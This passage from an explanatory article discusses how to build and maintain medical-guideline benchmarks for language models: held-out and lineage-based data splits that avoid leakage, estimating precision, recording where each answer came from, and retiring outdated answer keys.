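A *held-out* recommendation is one that testers exclude from training and use only for testing. They could divide DriftMedQA's 195 recommendations into five groups of 39, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested once.

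Training a model on some recommendations should barely change its knowledge of unrelated ones held out of training. If its scores on the held-out group change anyway, the cause is probably a general shift in how it answers. Comparing score changes on the trained and held-out groups separates this shift from what the model learned about particular recommendations. The figures below are invented.

| Recommendations | Adherence before (%) | Adherence after (%) | Rejection before (%) | Rejection after (%) |
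|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 80 | 90 | 40 | 80 |
| Held out | 80 | 70 | 40 | 60 |

Rejection rises by 40 points on the recommendations used in training and by 20 points on the held-out ones, where adherence falls by 10 points. About half of the gain in rejection on the training recommendations therefore comes from the model becoming stricter or recognising edited text. The other half comes from learning those particular recommendations, which also more than made up for the loss of adherence.

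The equivalent test for retrieval is to remove the correct recommendation from the database and see whether the model still endorses the advice. In DriftMedQA, the correct recommendation was already missing from the retrieved text in 8% of the 4,290 scenarios (about 343), but Wu and colleagues do not report those results separately.

### Splitting by guideline family

A random split between training and test data can leak answers when recommendations are related. Suppose a society revised a guideline in 2018, 2021 and 2024. The 2021 recommendation is the new version in the 2018–2021 pair and the old version in the 2021–2024 pair. If the first pair is in the training data and the second is in the test set, the model has already seen the 2021 recommendation and learned to prefer it, but the correct test answer is to reject it.

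Zeng and colleagues avoided this by splitting ChronoEvo by *lineage*, the chain of successive versions of one guideline. They put every change from a lineage into the same group, so no guideline version appears in more than one group. This gave 1,367 changes for training, 171 for development (adjusting a method before the final test) and 171 for testing. The split is for researchers who want to train models on ChronoEvo. Their own results use all 1,709 changes, which is legitimate because they trained no model on them.

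Estimates from the smaller test group are less precise. With 171 changes, the 95% interval for a full-incorporation rate like Qwen3-4B's 58.5% would extend about 7 points either side, even without allowing for clustering. At a retention rate of 5.9%, only about ten answers would contain outdated content, too few to compare the kinds of change. Researchers who need to measure retention could use several splits in turn, so that every lineage is eventually in the test group.

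Splitting by lineage also cannot guarantee that the test recommendations are new to the model. Two societies may publish almost the same recommendation in separate lineages, and a model may have read both guidelines in its original training. For DriftMedQA, the strictest split would be by disease, with training on HIV and testing on diabetes, or the reverse.

### Keeping the key up to date

MedGUIDE's lung answers went out of date much faster than its liver answers. If the key was two to three years old when Huang and colleagues' experts checked it, and answers expired at a steady rate, about a quarter to a third of the lung answers expired each year, compared with 3% to 4% of the liver answers. To keep at least 95% of answers valid, testers would have to review the lung questions roughly every two months and the liver questions every year or two. A single review date for the whole benchmark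 would be too late for the lung questions or sooner than necessary for the liver questions, so it makes more sense to check each question whenever its guideline is updated.

Testers can do this only if they know where each answer came from. A record for the hepatitis B threshold might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuing body | World Health Organization |
| Guideline version | Chronic hepatitis B, 29 March 2024 |
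| Patients | Adults with raised ALT and no other reason for treatment |
| Current recommendation | Treat if viral DNA is above 2,000 IU/mL |
| Superseded recommendation | Treat if viral DNA is above 20,000 IU/mL (2015) |
| Guideline family | WHO guidelines on hepatitis B |
| Last check and next check | A date for each |
| Status | In use, under review or retired |

Testers can use the guideline family to keep related questions together when they split the data. When guidelines conflict, they can also use the issuing body and version to keep two records for the same patient and report two scores.

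Language models can do some of the checking for outdated answers. Bergamaschi and colleagues used one to compare the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice's American topics. The publisher had revised 283 topics, of which 140 contained a substantive clinical change, and the researchers generated 630 new scenarios from those. The other revisions needed no new questions, so a clinician could concentrate on the 140.

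When a recommendation changes, testers should retire the old question and publish the date, rather than silently replace the answer. Otherwise two papers could report scores on the same benchmark using different answer keys. The retired answer is still useful because it and its replacement form a real pair of outdated and current recommendations. Testers who maintain a benchmark for several years would collect such pairs through routine updates. To compare models tested in different years, researchers could rescore them only on the questions whose answers stayed the same.

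Old answer keys stay in use when they have no retirement date. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (October 2026) evaluates methods on all 7,747 MedGUIDE questions, although Huang and colleagues had already found most of the lung answers out of date. It also uses MEGA-CDP, a benchmark in which the model is given the relevant guideline with each patient's record and must follow it step by step. An old key does much less damage there, because the right answer depends on the guideline in the prompt and does not change when a new edition comes out.
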